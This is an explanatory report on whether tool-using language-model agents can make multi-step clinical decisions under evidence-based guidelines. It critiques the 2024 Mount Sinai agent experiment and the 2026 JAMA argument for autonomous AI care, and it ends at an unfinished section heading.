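# Can tool-using large language models carry out multi-step clinical decision-making under evidence-based medicine guidelines?

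## What guideline-directed care requires and what a tool-using model is

Large language models are programs that learn to write text from very large amounts of existing text. They do well on medical exams, but treating a patient also requires a series of decisions, in line with published medical guidance, about what to ask the patient, which tests to order, what the diagnosis is and what to prescribe. Some researchers think AI can already do this alone, some think it can do so only under a physician, and some think it is not yet safe. Which view is right depends on what doctors mean by evidence-based care and what engineers mean by a model that uses tools.

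### Evidence-based medicine and its guidelines

The usual definition of evidence-based medicine comes from a BMJ editorial, *Evidence based medicine* (Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1996), which calls it "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of individual patients. Sackett and colleagues wanted doctors to combine research with their own clinical skill, which includes noticing what a particular patient wants and fears. Doctors need new research to stay up to date, but if they rely on research alone, they may give a treatment that works on average to someone it doesn't suit. Critics at the time complained of "cookbook" medicine, and Sackett and colleagues answered that someone still has to decide whether a guideline fits the patient and should be applied.

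No working doctor can keep up with the research. The same editorial estimated that doing so in general medicine would mean reading 19 articles a day, every day of the year, while British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week. Guideline panels do that reading for doctors. The US Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* defined a clinical guideline as a set of statements that includes recommendations based on a systematic review (a search for all the studies on a question, with an appraisal of each) and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives.

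A guideline panel first specifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes its question covers. Once reviewers have gathered the studies, the panel rates how far to trust them. The standard scheme is GRADE, which more than 110 organisations endorse (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023, *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*). It has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high, and observational studies start at low. The panel then considers whether the studies had design flaws, were too small, contradicted each other or covered the wrong patients, and whether studies with disappointing results went unpublished. It rates each outcome separately. For baricitinib, an anti-inflammatory drug, in severe covid, four trials with 10,815 patients gave high certainty that it lowers deaths from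 130 to 110 per 1,000, but only moderate certainty about its effect on the need for a ventilator.

The strength of a treatment recommendation is a separate judgement. Lima and colleagues explain that a strong recommendation implies that nearly all well-informed patients would choose the same thing. With a weak (or "conditional") one, most would but some wouldn't, so the doctor has to ask what the patient prefers. Under the current rules, set out in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), panels generally make strong recommendations only on evidence of high or moderate certainty. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, uses "offer" where the evidence of benefit is clear and strong, and "consider", which is not an order, where the benefit is less certain.

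A panel's reasoning is often less clear-cut than its recommendation suggests. For NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), the committee considered whether to add corticosteroids to antibiotics. The trials showed fewer deaths with steroids, particularly among the sickest adults, but also more high blood sugar and, in milder cases, more secondary infections. The committee therefore favoured steroids only for high-severity pneumonia caught outside hospital. It suggested starting with intravenous hydrocortisone, although no study had compared the steroids directly. A trial published after the review closed did not show the large benefit its investigators had set as their target. The committee discussed it, had doubts about its methods, and kept the recommendation.

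### One patient with pneumonia

Suppose a woman of 70 sees her family doctor after four days of cough and fever. The doctor takes a history, asking whether she is breathless, whether she smokes, what other illnesses she has, what medicines she takes and whether penicillin has ever given her a rash. The doctor then examines her, measuring her breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level and listening to her chest. From the history and examination, the doctor forms a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of what could explain the findings. Pneumonia ranks first, and the list also includes bronchitis, a flare-up of chronic lung disease and heart failure.

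NICE's advice on severity starts once the doctor has diagnosed pneumonia. If the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor can follow every later recommendation and still treat the wrong disease.

The doctor now calculates the woman's CRB65 score, which gives one point each for new confusion, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. She is clear-headed, breathes 22 times a minute and has normal blood pressure, so she scores 1, for her age. Her risk of dying within 30 days is therefore between 1% and 10%. She can stay at home with advice on when to call back, or the doctor can refer her to a service that monitors patients at home, to a same-day unit or to hospital. At a score of 2, NICE advises the doctor to consider hospital. A patient with a low score may still count as moderately or severely ill if their oxygen level is unusually low. Whatever the score, the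 choice of place also depends on what the patient wants and who is at home to help.

Now change one finding and make her confused. She scores 2 and goes to hospital, where a chest X-ray supports the diagnosis. The hospital's version of the score, CURB65, adds a point for raised urea in the blood. If hers is high, her total is 3, and her estimated risk of death passes 15%. If the doctors also judge her to be severely ill, that blood result changes the antibiotic and brings in the question of steroids. A penicillin allergy would change the antibiotic again. The adult choices in NICE's *Recommendations*, all for five days, run as follows:

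| Severity | First choice | With penicillin allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Amoxicillin | Doxycycline or clarithromycin; erythromycin in pregnancy |
| Moderate | Amoxicillin, plus clarithromycin (erythromycin in pregnancy) if the doctor suspects less usual bacteria | Doxycycline or clarithromycin |
| High | Co-amoxiclav plus clarithromycin (erythromycin in pregnancy) | Levofloxacin, or a microbiologist's advice if that is unsuitable |

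Her care continues after the prescription. If she receives intravenous antibiotics, the team reviews them within 48 hours and switches her to tablets if possible. When laboratory results arrive, the doctors may switch to a narrower-spectrum antibiotic. They stop treatment after five days unless she is still unstable or the results show that she needs a longer course. If she doesn't improve as expected, they reassess her and consider causes that antibiotics don't treat, such as influenza. Because she is over 50, they consider another chest X-ray six weeks after she goes home, in case the pneumonia hid a cancer on the first one.

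Following a guideline is not compulsory. NICE expects professionals to take the guideline fully into account but leaves the decision to them and the patient. Researchers who measure guideline adherence, the degree to which decisions match the recommendations, therefore have to allow for justified departures.

### What an exam question leaves out

An exam question about the same woman would fit in a paragraph. It would give her age, confusion, urea and allergy, leave out most of the irrelevant details, and offer four antibiotics to choose from. The examiner would already have taken the history, ordered the tests, picked out the relevant findings and narrowed the possible answers to four.

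Models began reaching pass marks on such questions in late 2022. *Large Language Models as Agents in the Clinic* (Miao, Mehandru and colleagues, 2023) cited a score of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4 on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The company OpenEvidence has since announced a score of 100%, as the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering*. Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unlike real medicine if the result had been bad.

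Giving a model answer options can raise its score substantially. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, and *Beyond MedQA* (2025), a review of clinical tests for language models, notes that some test designers use ten options for that reason. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested seven models on the same diagnostic questions with and without the options. On one set of skin cases, the average score fell from 79.7% to 44.3% when the options were removed. Guessing explains only part of that drop. If each question had four options, a model that knew 44.3% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 58%. The remaining 21 points or so presumably come from recognising answers the model would not have produced unprompted. On another set, GPT-5 mini fell from 100% to 84.8%. Most of the seven models are small, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may well lose less.

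Models are also less accurate when information is missing, as it is at the start of every real consultation. All the studies that *Beyond MedQA* reviewed found that models did markedly worse with part of a case than with the whole case.

A deeper objection is that exam scores may not measure a model's readiness to practise. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, borrow the term "construct validity" from psychology. A test has it if differences in scores reflect differences in the ability the test claims to measure. Licensing exams check that a person has the baseline knowledge to start practising, and examiners have refined them over decades by watching how people perform. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the link between score and readiness also holds for a model. The scores still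 have some value, since a model that lacked the knowledge would surely treat patients badly, but it is unclear how much more a high score shows.

Most research nonetheless tests models on exams. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models that Alaa and colleagues examined, 60% used benchmarks built from exams, and the other 40% used hospital data. A broader review, which Science News describes in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, found real patient data in only 5% of studies, so the most cited papers may overstate how often the field uses such data.

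A study can have "evidence-based medicine" in its title without testing decisions about patients. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2025) compared seven models on tasks such as summarising randomised trials and simplifying medical text, which are useful to a guideline panel but don't involve a patient.

### Models, tools and the agent loop

A language model takes in text and calculates which word fragment is likely to come next. It adds a fragment, then repeats the process with the longer text. Developers first train it on a vast collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Its medical knowledge is stored in numbers set during training. By itself, the model can only produce text, so it can write that a patient needs a urea test but cannot order one.

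A tool connects that text to something outside the model. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as ordering a blood test or searching a library of guidelines, and describes each one. To use a function, the model writes a request in a set format. Ordinary software detects the request, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop of this kind. With the 70-year-old woman, an agent might begin with only her age and her complaint. It asks about her breathing, then requests her vital signs, then her urea, then the pneumonia guideline. Each answer or result is added to the text the model uses to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or prescription, or reaches a step limit. The system's developers set its autonomy by deciding whether the prescription takes effect at once or waits for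 a doctor's signature.

Looking up the guideline is an example of retrieval, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input. A common method splits documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The software converts the query in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to it.

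Retrieval matters because guidelines change after a model's training ends. NICE's *Update information* shows that its pneumonia guideline was amended in January 2026, four months after publication, to reflect safety advice on the family of antibiotics that includes levofloxacin. A model that finished training in late 2025 could not have learned of that amendment from its training text. But the search can return the wrong passage, and the guideline itself may be out of date. Lima and colleagues cite the 2021 European heart failure guideline, which did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs, for one common form of the disease. Trials published shortly after the panel's deadline showed that these drugs reduce hospital admissions in such patients, but the advice had still not changed by February 2023.

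Medical schools test something closer to this loop with the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, in which students have to take histories, examine patients and cope with the unexpected. In 2023 Miao and colleagues called for an equivalent for AI, with simulated clinics in place of fixed questions. In January 2024 a group at Mount Sinai in New York published an early test of a tool-using agent for guideline-directed care.

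### How errors add up over several steps

A sequence of decisions is harder to get right than a single one, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a case takes eight steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent of one another and nobody corrects them, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

So about one case in three contains at least one mistake. To complete 95% of cases without a mistake, the agent would need to be right about 99.4% of the time at each step.

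Real errors probably aren't independent. A confusing patient makes several steps hard at once, and a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong tests and treatment. If each step is still right 95% of the time overall, clustered errors leave more cases free of mistakes than independent errors would, but the cases that go wrong contain several mistakes. The share of cases that are entirely right ranges from 60%, if no two errors ever fall on the same patient, to 95%, if all the errors fall on the same patients.

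Later steps can also correct errors made in earlier ones. The 48-hour review, the laboratory results and the reassessment of a patient who isn't improving give somebody a chance to notice a mistake. If such checks caught half of each step's errors in time, the 66% would rise to about 82%. How many they catch depends on who is checking and how quickly the mistake does harm. A needless blood test can be caught at the next review, but amoxicillin prescribed to a patient with a severe penicillin allergy has to be caught before the first dose.

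## The Mount Sinai experiment of 2024

The Mount Sinai group stated its claim in the title of its paper, *Generative Large Language Models are autonomous practitioners of evidence-based medicine*, which appeared online in January 2024. At the time, hospitals were planning much smaller tasks for language models. UC San Diego Health, for instance, was working on using GPT-4 to handle patient messages (Mehandru, Miao and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic*). In August, Vaid, Lampert and colleagues (2024) published a revision of the Mount Sinai paper, retitled *Natural Language Programming in Medicine*, with different models, new scores and a more cautious conclusion. The question in both versions is whether a language model with the right tools can decide what to do next for a hospital patient without a doctor directing it.

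### The cases and the tools

The test used 25 real cases, five each from cardiology, critical care, emergency medicine, genetics and internal medicine. Clinicians chose the kind of patients a specialist in each field would expect to see. They turned each patient's record into a structured file with the history, examination findings and test results. The agent started without this information and had to request it through eight tools.

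Three of the tools cover the start of a consultation, returning the patient's symptoms, past medical history and physical examination findings respectively. The agent can use each tool only once and cannot ask it questions, so it receives everything on file about that subject. In a real hospital, staff would collect this information. An agent treating the woman with pneumonia would not need to think of asking about a penicillin allergy, because any allergy on file would be included in her history.

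The agent has more choice over tests. It picks laboratory tests from a list that Vaid and colleagues pooled from all 25 cases, because a list of only one patient's tests could have given the diagnosis away, for example by including a rare genetic test. The agent can order several laboratory tests at once but must name each exactly ("serum albumin", not "albumin"). Each result comes with an interpretation, such as "elevated". The agent orders scans in a similar way, but one at a time, and receives the conclusion of the scan report, not the image. Another tool returns the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In some cases the agent can also use an older kind of machine-learning model, which gives the probability of a particular outcome.

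The last tool looks up guidelines. The agent submits its most likely diagnosis and gets back a summary with two headings, initial assessment and initial treatment. GPT-4 wrote these summaries because some of the full guidelines were too long to fit in the prompt. The agent must use this tool once before it answers. If the guideline recommends an available test that the agent hasn't ordered, the agent must order it. If the hospital has its own guideline, that guideline takes precedence.

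Vaid and colleagues told the model to act as a "professor of medicine" and to write down a thought before each action. The question in every case was "What is the next best step in management?" The loop of thoughts and actions ended when the model gave its final answer.

The instructions contain a fair amount of clinical judgement. They tell the agent to try further laboratory tests before scans, to start with the most relevant scan, and to get an ECG however certain the diagnosis seems, since the test is cheap and harmless. When an agent following these instructions orders tests sensibly, some of that judgement came from the people who wrote the prompt.

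### A heart attack, step by step

The January version includes a sample run in which GPT-4 handles a patient with a heart attack. In most heart attacks a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart, and the muscle beyond the clot begins to die. The agent starts with only the standard question and the list of tools.

The history and examination narrow the possible diagnoses. This patient had an S3 gallop, an extra heart sound that can mean the heart is failing to pump properly. That finding also affects treatment. Most heart-attack patients should start a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, within 24 hours. The pocket edition of the older American guideline, in Guideline Central's *ACC GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, makes an exception for patients with signs of heart failure, and the current guideline keeps an exception for acute heart failure. An agent that followed a summary omitting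 the exception could harm this patient.

The ECG is the most urgent test. In a STEMI, a type of heart attack, the ST segment of the tracing is raised, which usually means that a coronary artery is completely blocked. In the current American guideline on heart attacks and related emergencies, Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2025) recommend that a trained clinician obtain and read an ECG within 10 minutes of the patient's arrival.

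Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, which doctors should measure with a blood test as soon as possible. But Rao and colleagues say that when the ECG already shows a STEMI, doctors shouldn't wait for the result before reopening the artery.

Vaid and colleagues point out that an agent may also order tests that are too expensive or that clinicians consider unnecessary. Their remedy is to tell the model to "only perform absolutely necessary investigations", or to tell it how long results take to come back. In the simulation, results arrive immediately, so an unnecessary test can lower the agent's score but does not harm the patient. In a real emergency, the delay from an unnecessary test may matter a great deal. Rao and colleagues cite a study of heart-attack patients whose hearts were pumping too weakly to supply the body. After the first hour, every further 10 minutes before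 treatment was associated with three or four more deaths per 100 patients.

GPT-4 gained access to the guidelines once it had made the correct diagnosis. They included the hospital's own rule that such patients must be transferred. Local rules take precedence, so the next best step was to arrange the transfer. The model could not have learned this rule from medical literature, so the case is a good example of why retrieval is useful. Vaid and colleagues give antibiotic resistance as another example. Resistance varies by place and changes over time, and hospitals already keep records of it that a model could read.

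Whether the transfer rule is good medicine depends on how far away the other hospital is. The preferred treatment for a STEMI is percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the blocked artery and opens it. According to Rao and colleagues, a hospital that can't do this should transfer the patient if PCI can start within 120 minutes of the first contact with medical staff. Otherwise, the patient should generally get a clot-dissolving drug and then go straight to a PCI hospital. A rule that only requires transfer leaves out the drug treatment. The rule may suit a hospital with a PCI centre nearby, but an agent told to put local rules first has little reason to check whether there is one.

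### The scores

In the January version, clinicians scored the models on correctness of the final answer, use of tools, adherence to guidelines and resistance to hallucination (inventing facts). GPT-4 did best overall. Its guideline adherence averaged 74% with retrieval and 63.5% without. GPT-4 could therefore produce a good part of what the guidelines recommend without retrieval, but it still fell well short of full adherence when given a summary.

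The August version gives marks out of 10. GPT-4's results were as follows, with the averages worked out from the five specialty scores:

| Specialty | Final answer | Tool use | Guideline adherence without retrieval | Guideline adherence with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 8.3 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Critical care | 10 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Emergency medicine | 7.5 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
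| Genetics | 8.6 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Internal medicine | 7.6 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Average | 8.4 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 7.8 |

Retrieval again helped in every specialty, but much of the average gain comes from the five internal medicine cases. Without them, adherence rises by 0.9 marks instead of 1.3. The internal medicine figure is also the least certain, because Vaid and colleagues give it as 8.2 in one place and 7.2 in another. The 52% improvement they report fits only 8.2, so 7.2 is probably a misprint. The January version has a similar inconsistency for internal medicine, with 75% in the text and 70% in the table. The overall average of 74% in that version fits the 70% figure.

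GPT-4 sometimes gave good final answers without using tests well. In genetics, it scored 8.6 for its answers but only 6.1 for tool use. Emergency medicine had its lowest score for guideline adherence, even though the guidelines were available.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came second in August, with its final answers averaging 7.8. It matched GPT-4 in cardiology and critical care and beat it in genetics. Nearly all of GPT-4's lead came from the five emergency cases, where GPT-4 scored 7.5 and Claude scored 4.4. Google's Gemini Pro averaged 3.4, mostly because it often failed to finish a case.

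The open models, which anyone can download and run, did far worse. Meta's LLaMA-2 70B completed cases only in critical care, and Meditron 70B, a version of LLaMA-2 with extra medical training, completed none. Vaid and colleagues note that some of the models that failed had equalled or beaten GPT-4 on individual benchmarks, including tests of retrieving clinical information. In this experiment they failed to follow long, complicated instructions over many turns, which an agent must do to complete a case, whatever its medical knowledge.

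Vaid and colleagues report a lack of hallucination even in models that otherwise performed poorly. They attribute this to the loop, which gives the model verified facts at each step and lets it drop wrong assumptions. That is plausible, since a model that can look up a blood result is less likely to make one up. But they didn't run the same cases without the loop, and a model that gives up early has fewer opportunities to invent anything.

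Clinicians rated each case as easy, medium or hard. Oddly, GPT-4's final answers scored a perfect 10 on the hard cases, higher than on the rest. Claude and Gemini did worse as cases got harder, as a human doctor probably would. Perhaps the features that make a case hard for clinicians, such as a rare disease, don't make it difficult for GPT-4. There may also have been too few hard cases for the pattern to mean anything.

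### From January to August

The January and August versions of the paper both include GPT-4, Gemini Pro, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral 8x7B. The August version omits GPT-3.5 and adds Claude 3 Opus and Meditron. The graders and the marking scale also changed, so the rise in GPT-4's guideline adherence from 74% to 7.8 out of 10 doesn't show that the agent improved.

The grading improved between January and August. In January, the clinician who prepared each case also graded the answers, knowing the patient's diagnosis and what the real doctors had done, and could easily have favoured an agent that made the same decisions. In August, two clinicians graded every response. The contributions section lists five people who both collected and evaluated cases and five more who only evaluated them, so each specialty seems to have gained a grader who hadn't chosen its cases.

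The conclusion changed most between January and August. In January the group wrote that language models "can be made to function as autonomous practitioners of evidence-based medicine". In August Vaid and colleagues wrote of models that "enhance and supplement clinical decision-making" and stressed that experts must be continuously involved. They also judged the open models they had tested unsuitable for autonomous work. But the August title still refers to "autonomous agents", and in the discussion they propose that properly vetted agents could assess patients on arrival in emergency departments or take histories in outpatient clinics.

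GPT-4 scored well both times, so its results don't explain the August version's softer tone. The January title claimed more than a test on 25 cases could support, and the August title is closer to what the experiment tested.

### How much the experiment can support

The most serious flaw is in the guideline tool, which returns a guideline only if the agent submits the correct diagnosis. The agent can therefore use the tool to confirm that its diagnosis is right, and has good reason to reconsider if it receives nothing. Real guideline libraries don't check the diagnosis, so a doctor who looks up heart failure for a patient with pneumonia still gets the heart failure guideline.

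Because the tool returns nothing for a wrong diagnosis, the experiment never tested whether an agent would follow the guideline for the wrong disease. In a real hospital, an agent that misdiagnosed four cases out of 25 would receive four authoritative documents recommending the wrong treatment. Here it receives none, and the blank response works as a warning. The agent may use the tool only once, so it can't keep guessing until a guideline appears, but it can still change its final answer.

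The same flaw makes the comparison with and without retrieval harder to interpret. Retrieval gave GPT-4 the text of the guideline and, in effect, confirmed its diagnosis, so some of the gain from 63.5% to 74% may have come from the confirmation. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have run a third condition in which they told the agent that its diagnosis was right but withheld the guideline. A simpler fix would be to return the guideline for whatever disease the agent names. It is also not entirely clear how strictly the rule applied in the August version, because according to one of its captions, the models saw guidelines for every case.

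The test menu may also have leaked information, though less of it. A result existed only if the patient's real doctors had ordered the test. When the agent requested a test they hadn't ordered, it presumably learned that the result was unavailable, which would hint that the doctors were thinking differently.

The study also used only 25 cases. If, as a rough illustration, GPT-4's score of 8.4 out of 10 is treated as 21 right answers out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. Each specialty has only five cases, so one bad answer can move its average by two marks, and most differences between specialties are too small to interpret. Vaid and colleagues accept that the sample was small and explain that people had to prepare every file and read every long answer. In their view, automatic marking can't judge whether the reasoning was sound or the tests were reasonable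 for that hospital. That is a fair reason to mark by hand, but careful marking doesn't make up for having so few cases.

No doctors took the test, so it is hard to say whether 8.4 is a good score. A specialist with the same eight tools might have scored 9.5, or 7 after losing marks for departing from the guideline summary. Doctors sometimes do worse on such tests than people assume. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test of clinical tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

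The Mount Sinai models are now dated. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in a version for clinicians, scored 59.0 on that test. On the company's earlier HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, OpenAI reports 32.0 for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and 59.8 for the later o3. The low scores of 2024, and especially the failures to finish a case, are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now. A stronger model would not fix the flaws in the design, because it would benefit from the same leak.

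Three months after the January version, Mehandru and colleagues argued that a proper test of a clinical agent would mark the intermediate steps and the use of tools as well as the answer, use a panel of human graders because clinicians disagree, and check the results on data from elsewhere. They also wanted randomised trials to find out whether simulations match real clinics. The Mount Sinai experiment marked tool use separately and by August had two graders for each answer, but it had no outside data and no randomised trial.

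Finally, the agent had to name only one step. A patient with a heart attack needs a transfer, then a procedure, then months of drugs that doctors adjust to the patient's response. In the Mount Sinai test, each case ended once the agent gave its recommendation, so GPT-4 never had to deal with the consequences of its advice. It did choose tests, read the results and use a local rule to recommend a next step, which was new at the time. Later agents have managed cases through to treatment.

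## The case that AI alone can deliver this care

The Mount Sinai group had softened its claim by August 2024. In 2026 JAMA, a leading American medical journal, published a bolder one. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel, a University of Pennsylvania bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla, chief executive of the virtual clinic Curai Health; and his father Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. They argue that autonomous AI will probably provide better care than physicians who use AI, at least in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking. They leave surgery, childbirth and other physical work to people for now.

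The argument has three premises. First, AI already equals or beats physicians at getting information from patients, making a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Second, the gap will probably widen, because models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them may lose skills. Third, where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. If all three are true, a doctor who checks the AI's work will tend to make care worse, contrary to what the American Medical Association and other professional bodies assume.

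Studies could refute any of these premises. But the conclusion that AI should work alone also requires the value judgement that accuracy at the five tasks matters more than whatever else a doctor gives a patient. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on medical AI calls AI-only care the "economy class", rejects that judgement. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he expects patients to keep valuing those other things even as AI improves.

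Three of the four authors have commercial interests in the field. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, his son's company. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in health care companies, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that people who profit from what they recommend write most of JAMA's essays, and he wants each such essay published with a rebuttal by someone with no such stake. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check closely which studies the authors relied on and which they set aside.

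### The five tasks

Emanuel and colleagues reviewed the research published since January 2024 that compares AI with physicians. Some of their main examples are below, with figures from Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

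| Task | Test and measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting information | Google's AMIE in 159 simulated consultations: favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaints | 97% | 50% |
| Differential diagnosis | OpenAI's o3 on complex cases: correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9% |
| Choosing tests | Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator on 56 difficult cases: cost per case | $2,396 | $2,963 |
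| Treatment | AMIE in simulated consultations: appropriate treatment prescribed | 90% | 37% |
| Chronic disease | Voice-based AI adjusting insulin in type 2 diabetes: median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Some of these large differences hold up after accounting for how the researchers ran the test. For instance, the physicians compared with o3 saw only 302 of its 377 cases. Even if o3 was right on all 75 of the others, it was still right on half of the 302, about three times the physicians' rate.

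Other comparisons handicapped the doctors. Microsoft's system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as its physicians, but those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. More recently, the company has said that its tool is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. In the comparison with AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations, consultations took place by text chat. *Beyond autonomy*, an article in favour of AI as a teammate, notes that this setting left out time pressure, real patients and responsibility for what happened to them. Doctors seldom take a history by typing, so the format probably lowered their scores as well.

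Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence comes from real patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles, an AI system questioned patients through a structured online chat and then recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the same patients and made their own recommendations, with access to the AI's. Over 461 visits, the AI's recommendations were rated optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. In the reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler use this result to answer the objection that AI outperforms physicians only when someone has organised the facts first. The result answers that objection well, but it is weaker evidence about physicians who review AI recommendations, because the physicians in this study may not have read them. The study also rated the recommendations, not the patients' recovery.

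Success at five separate tasks isn't enough, because errors can carry over from one step to the next, and in most of these tests somebody supplied correct information at the start of the task. Testing the whole chain would require a trial in which the AI starts with an undiagnosed patient and nobody corrects its mistakes between steps. The insulin trial falls far short of this, because its patients already had a diagnosis and a drug, and only the dose needed adjusting.

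### Improving models and fading skills

The claim that models will keep improving is the easiest to accept. Most of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues reviewed predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and many tested a model without instructions suited to the clinical task. They dismiss a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, since 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT.

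If models only get better, favourable results from older models still count, while old defeats are weak evidence about today's models. Treating the two differently may look one-sided, since some of the favourable results come from GPT-4 and o3, which are also out of date, but it follows from that assumption. The reasoning fails where the test was flawed. If an expert had assembled the case, a newer model would also do well, but the result still wouldn't show how it performs when no expert has done so. A small number of the recent studies also found that physicians matched or beat AI, for example on cases with atypical features. Repeating those studies with current models would show whether they still have this weakness.

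There is less evidence that doctors are losing skills. The main example is colonoscopy, where endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) appear to have become less proficient after working with AI. *From de-skilling to up-skilling* cites research in which endoscopists with AI assistance found more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Both findings can be true, because a doctor may do better with the software and worse when it is switched off. To establish a general decline, researchers would have to test doctors in several specialties without AI, both before and after they start using it.

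Emanuel conceded to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI when a power failure or cyberattack takes the computers down. Those doctors will have to keep practising tasks that the AI does better, or they will lose the ability to step in. Comparisons of accuracy leave out this drawback of AI autonomy.

### Why a doctor's check could do harm

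The most surprising premise is that a supervisor makes a good system worse. Some simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. A doctor reviews every decision, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrules a share *w* of the right ones. The review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *w*

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor corrects half of its errors, the review helps as long as the doctor wrongly changes fewer than about one in 18 correct decisions. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, the limit is about one in 2,000. Emanuel, also using a figure of 99.9%, likewise told Southwick that the better the AI becomes, the more likely a doctor who changes its decision is to introduce an error.

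The authors support the premise with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, on people working with AI, and with the history of chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years after that, the best teams of people and computers could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 they no longer could.

Chess is a favourable example for them because the program sees the whole board. In medicine, a doctor may have information that the model lacks, such as a smell of alcohol on the patient's breath or a relative's remark in the corridor. A critical response that appears with Prasad's post argues that when researchers have already checked and edited the case used in a medical experiment, the physician has no false facts left to correct, so the study can't measure one of the most useful things a physician might do.

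The inequality also counts all errors equally. A doctor who changes 20 sound prescriptions but stops a patient with a severe penicillin allergy from getting amoxicillin has lowered the AI's accuracy, but has quite possibly saved a life. A fair test would weigh errors by the harm they do and compare AI alone, physicians alone and the two together on the same unedited patient cases.

Whatever such a test found, the premise applies only where AI is consistently superior. Emanuel and colleagues write that AI "rivals or outperforms" physicians at the five tasks. That is a lower standard, because a physician's second opinion may still improve the decisions of a model that is only as good as the physician. They make an exception for radiology, where they expect the combination of AI and physician to work best because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

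### Patients with no doctor to see

Another argument for autonomy is that for many patients the alternative to an AI is care that comes too late, or none, so the AI doesn't have to be better than doctors. Vinod Khosla made this case in a 2017 Xconomy interview, *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)*. He complained that American medicine was becoming less accessible and predicted that anything based on computing would eventually cost almost nothing. An essay from his investment firm, Khosla Ventures, describes medical expertise as rationed because it is expensive.

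An AI that is less accurate than doctors could still treat more patients correctly if it reached more of them. Suppose doctors give the right treatment to 90% of the patients they see, but only 60 of every 100 patients see one in time. Then 54 of the 100 get the right treatment. An AI that reached all 100 and was right 75% of the time would treat 75 correctly. It would also treat 25 wrongly, compared with six for the doctors, and some of those 25 might have been better off with no treatment. To judge the argument, researchers would need to know how patients without a doctor fare now and how they fare with the AI.

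Physician supervision may also be weakest where patients need it most. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the view of a scholar named Price that clinicians have little time to check an AI carefully, especially in poorly funded settings. Requiring a doctor to approve every decision could therefore add cost and delay for poorer patients while giving them little protection.

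This argument supports offering AI to people who can't get a doctor, but it doesn't justify taking the doctor away from people who have one. An AI can't examine a patient or draw blood, so a place without clinicians may lack the findings and test results the AI would need.

### What to automate first

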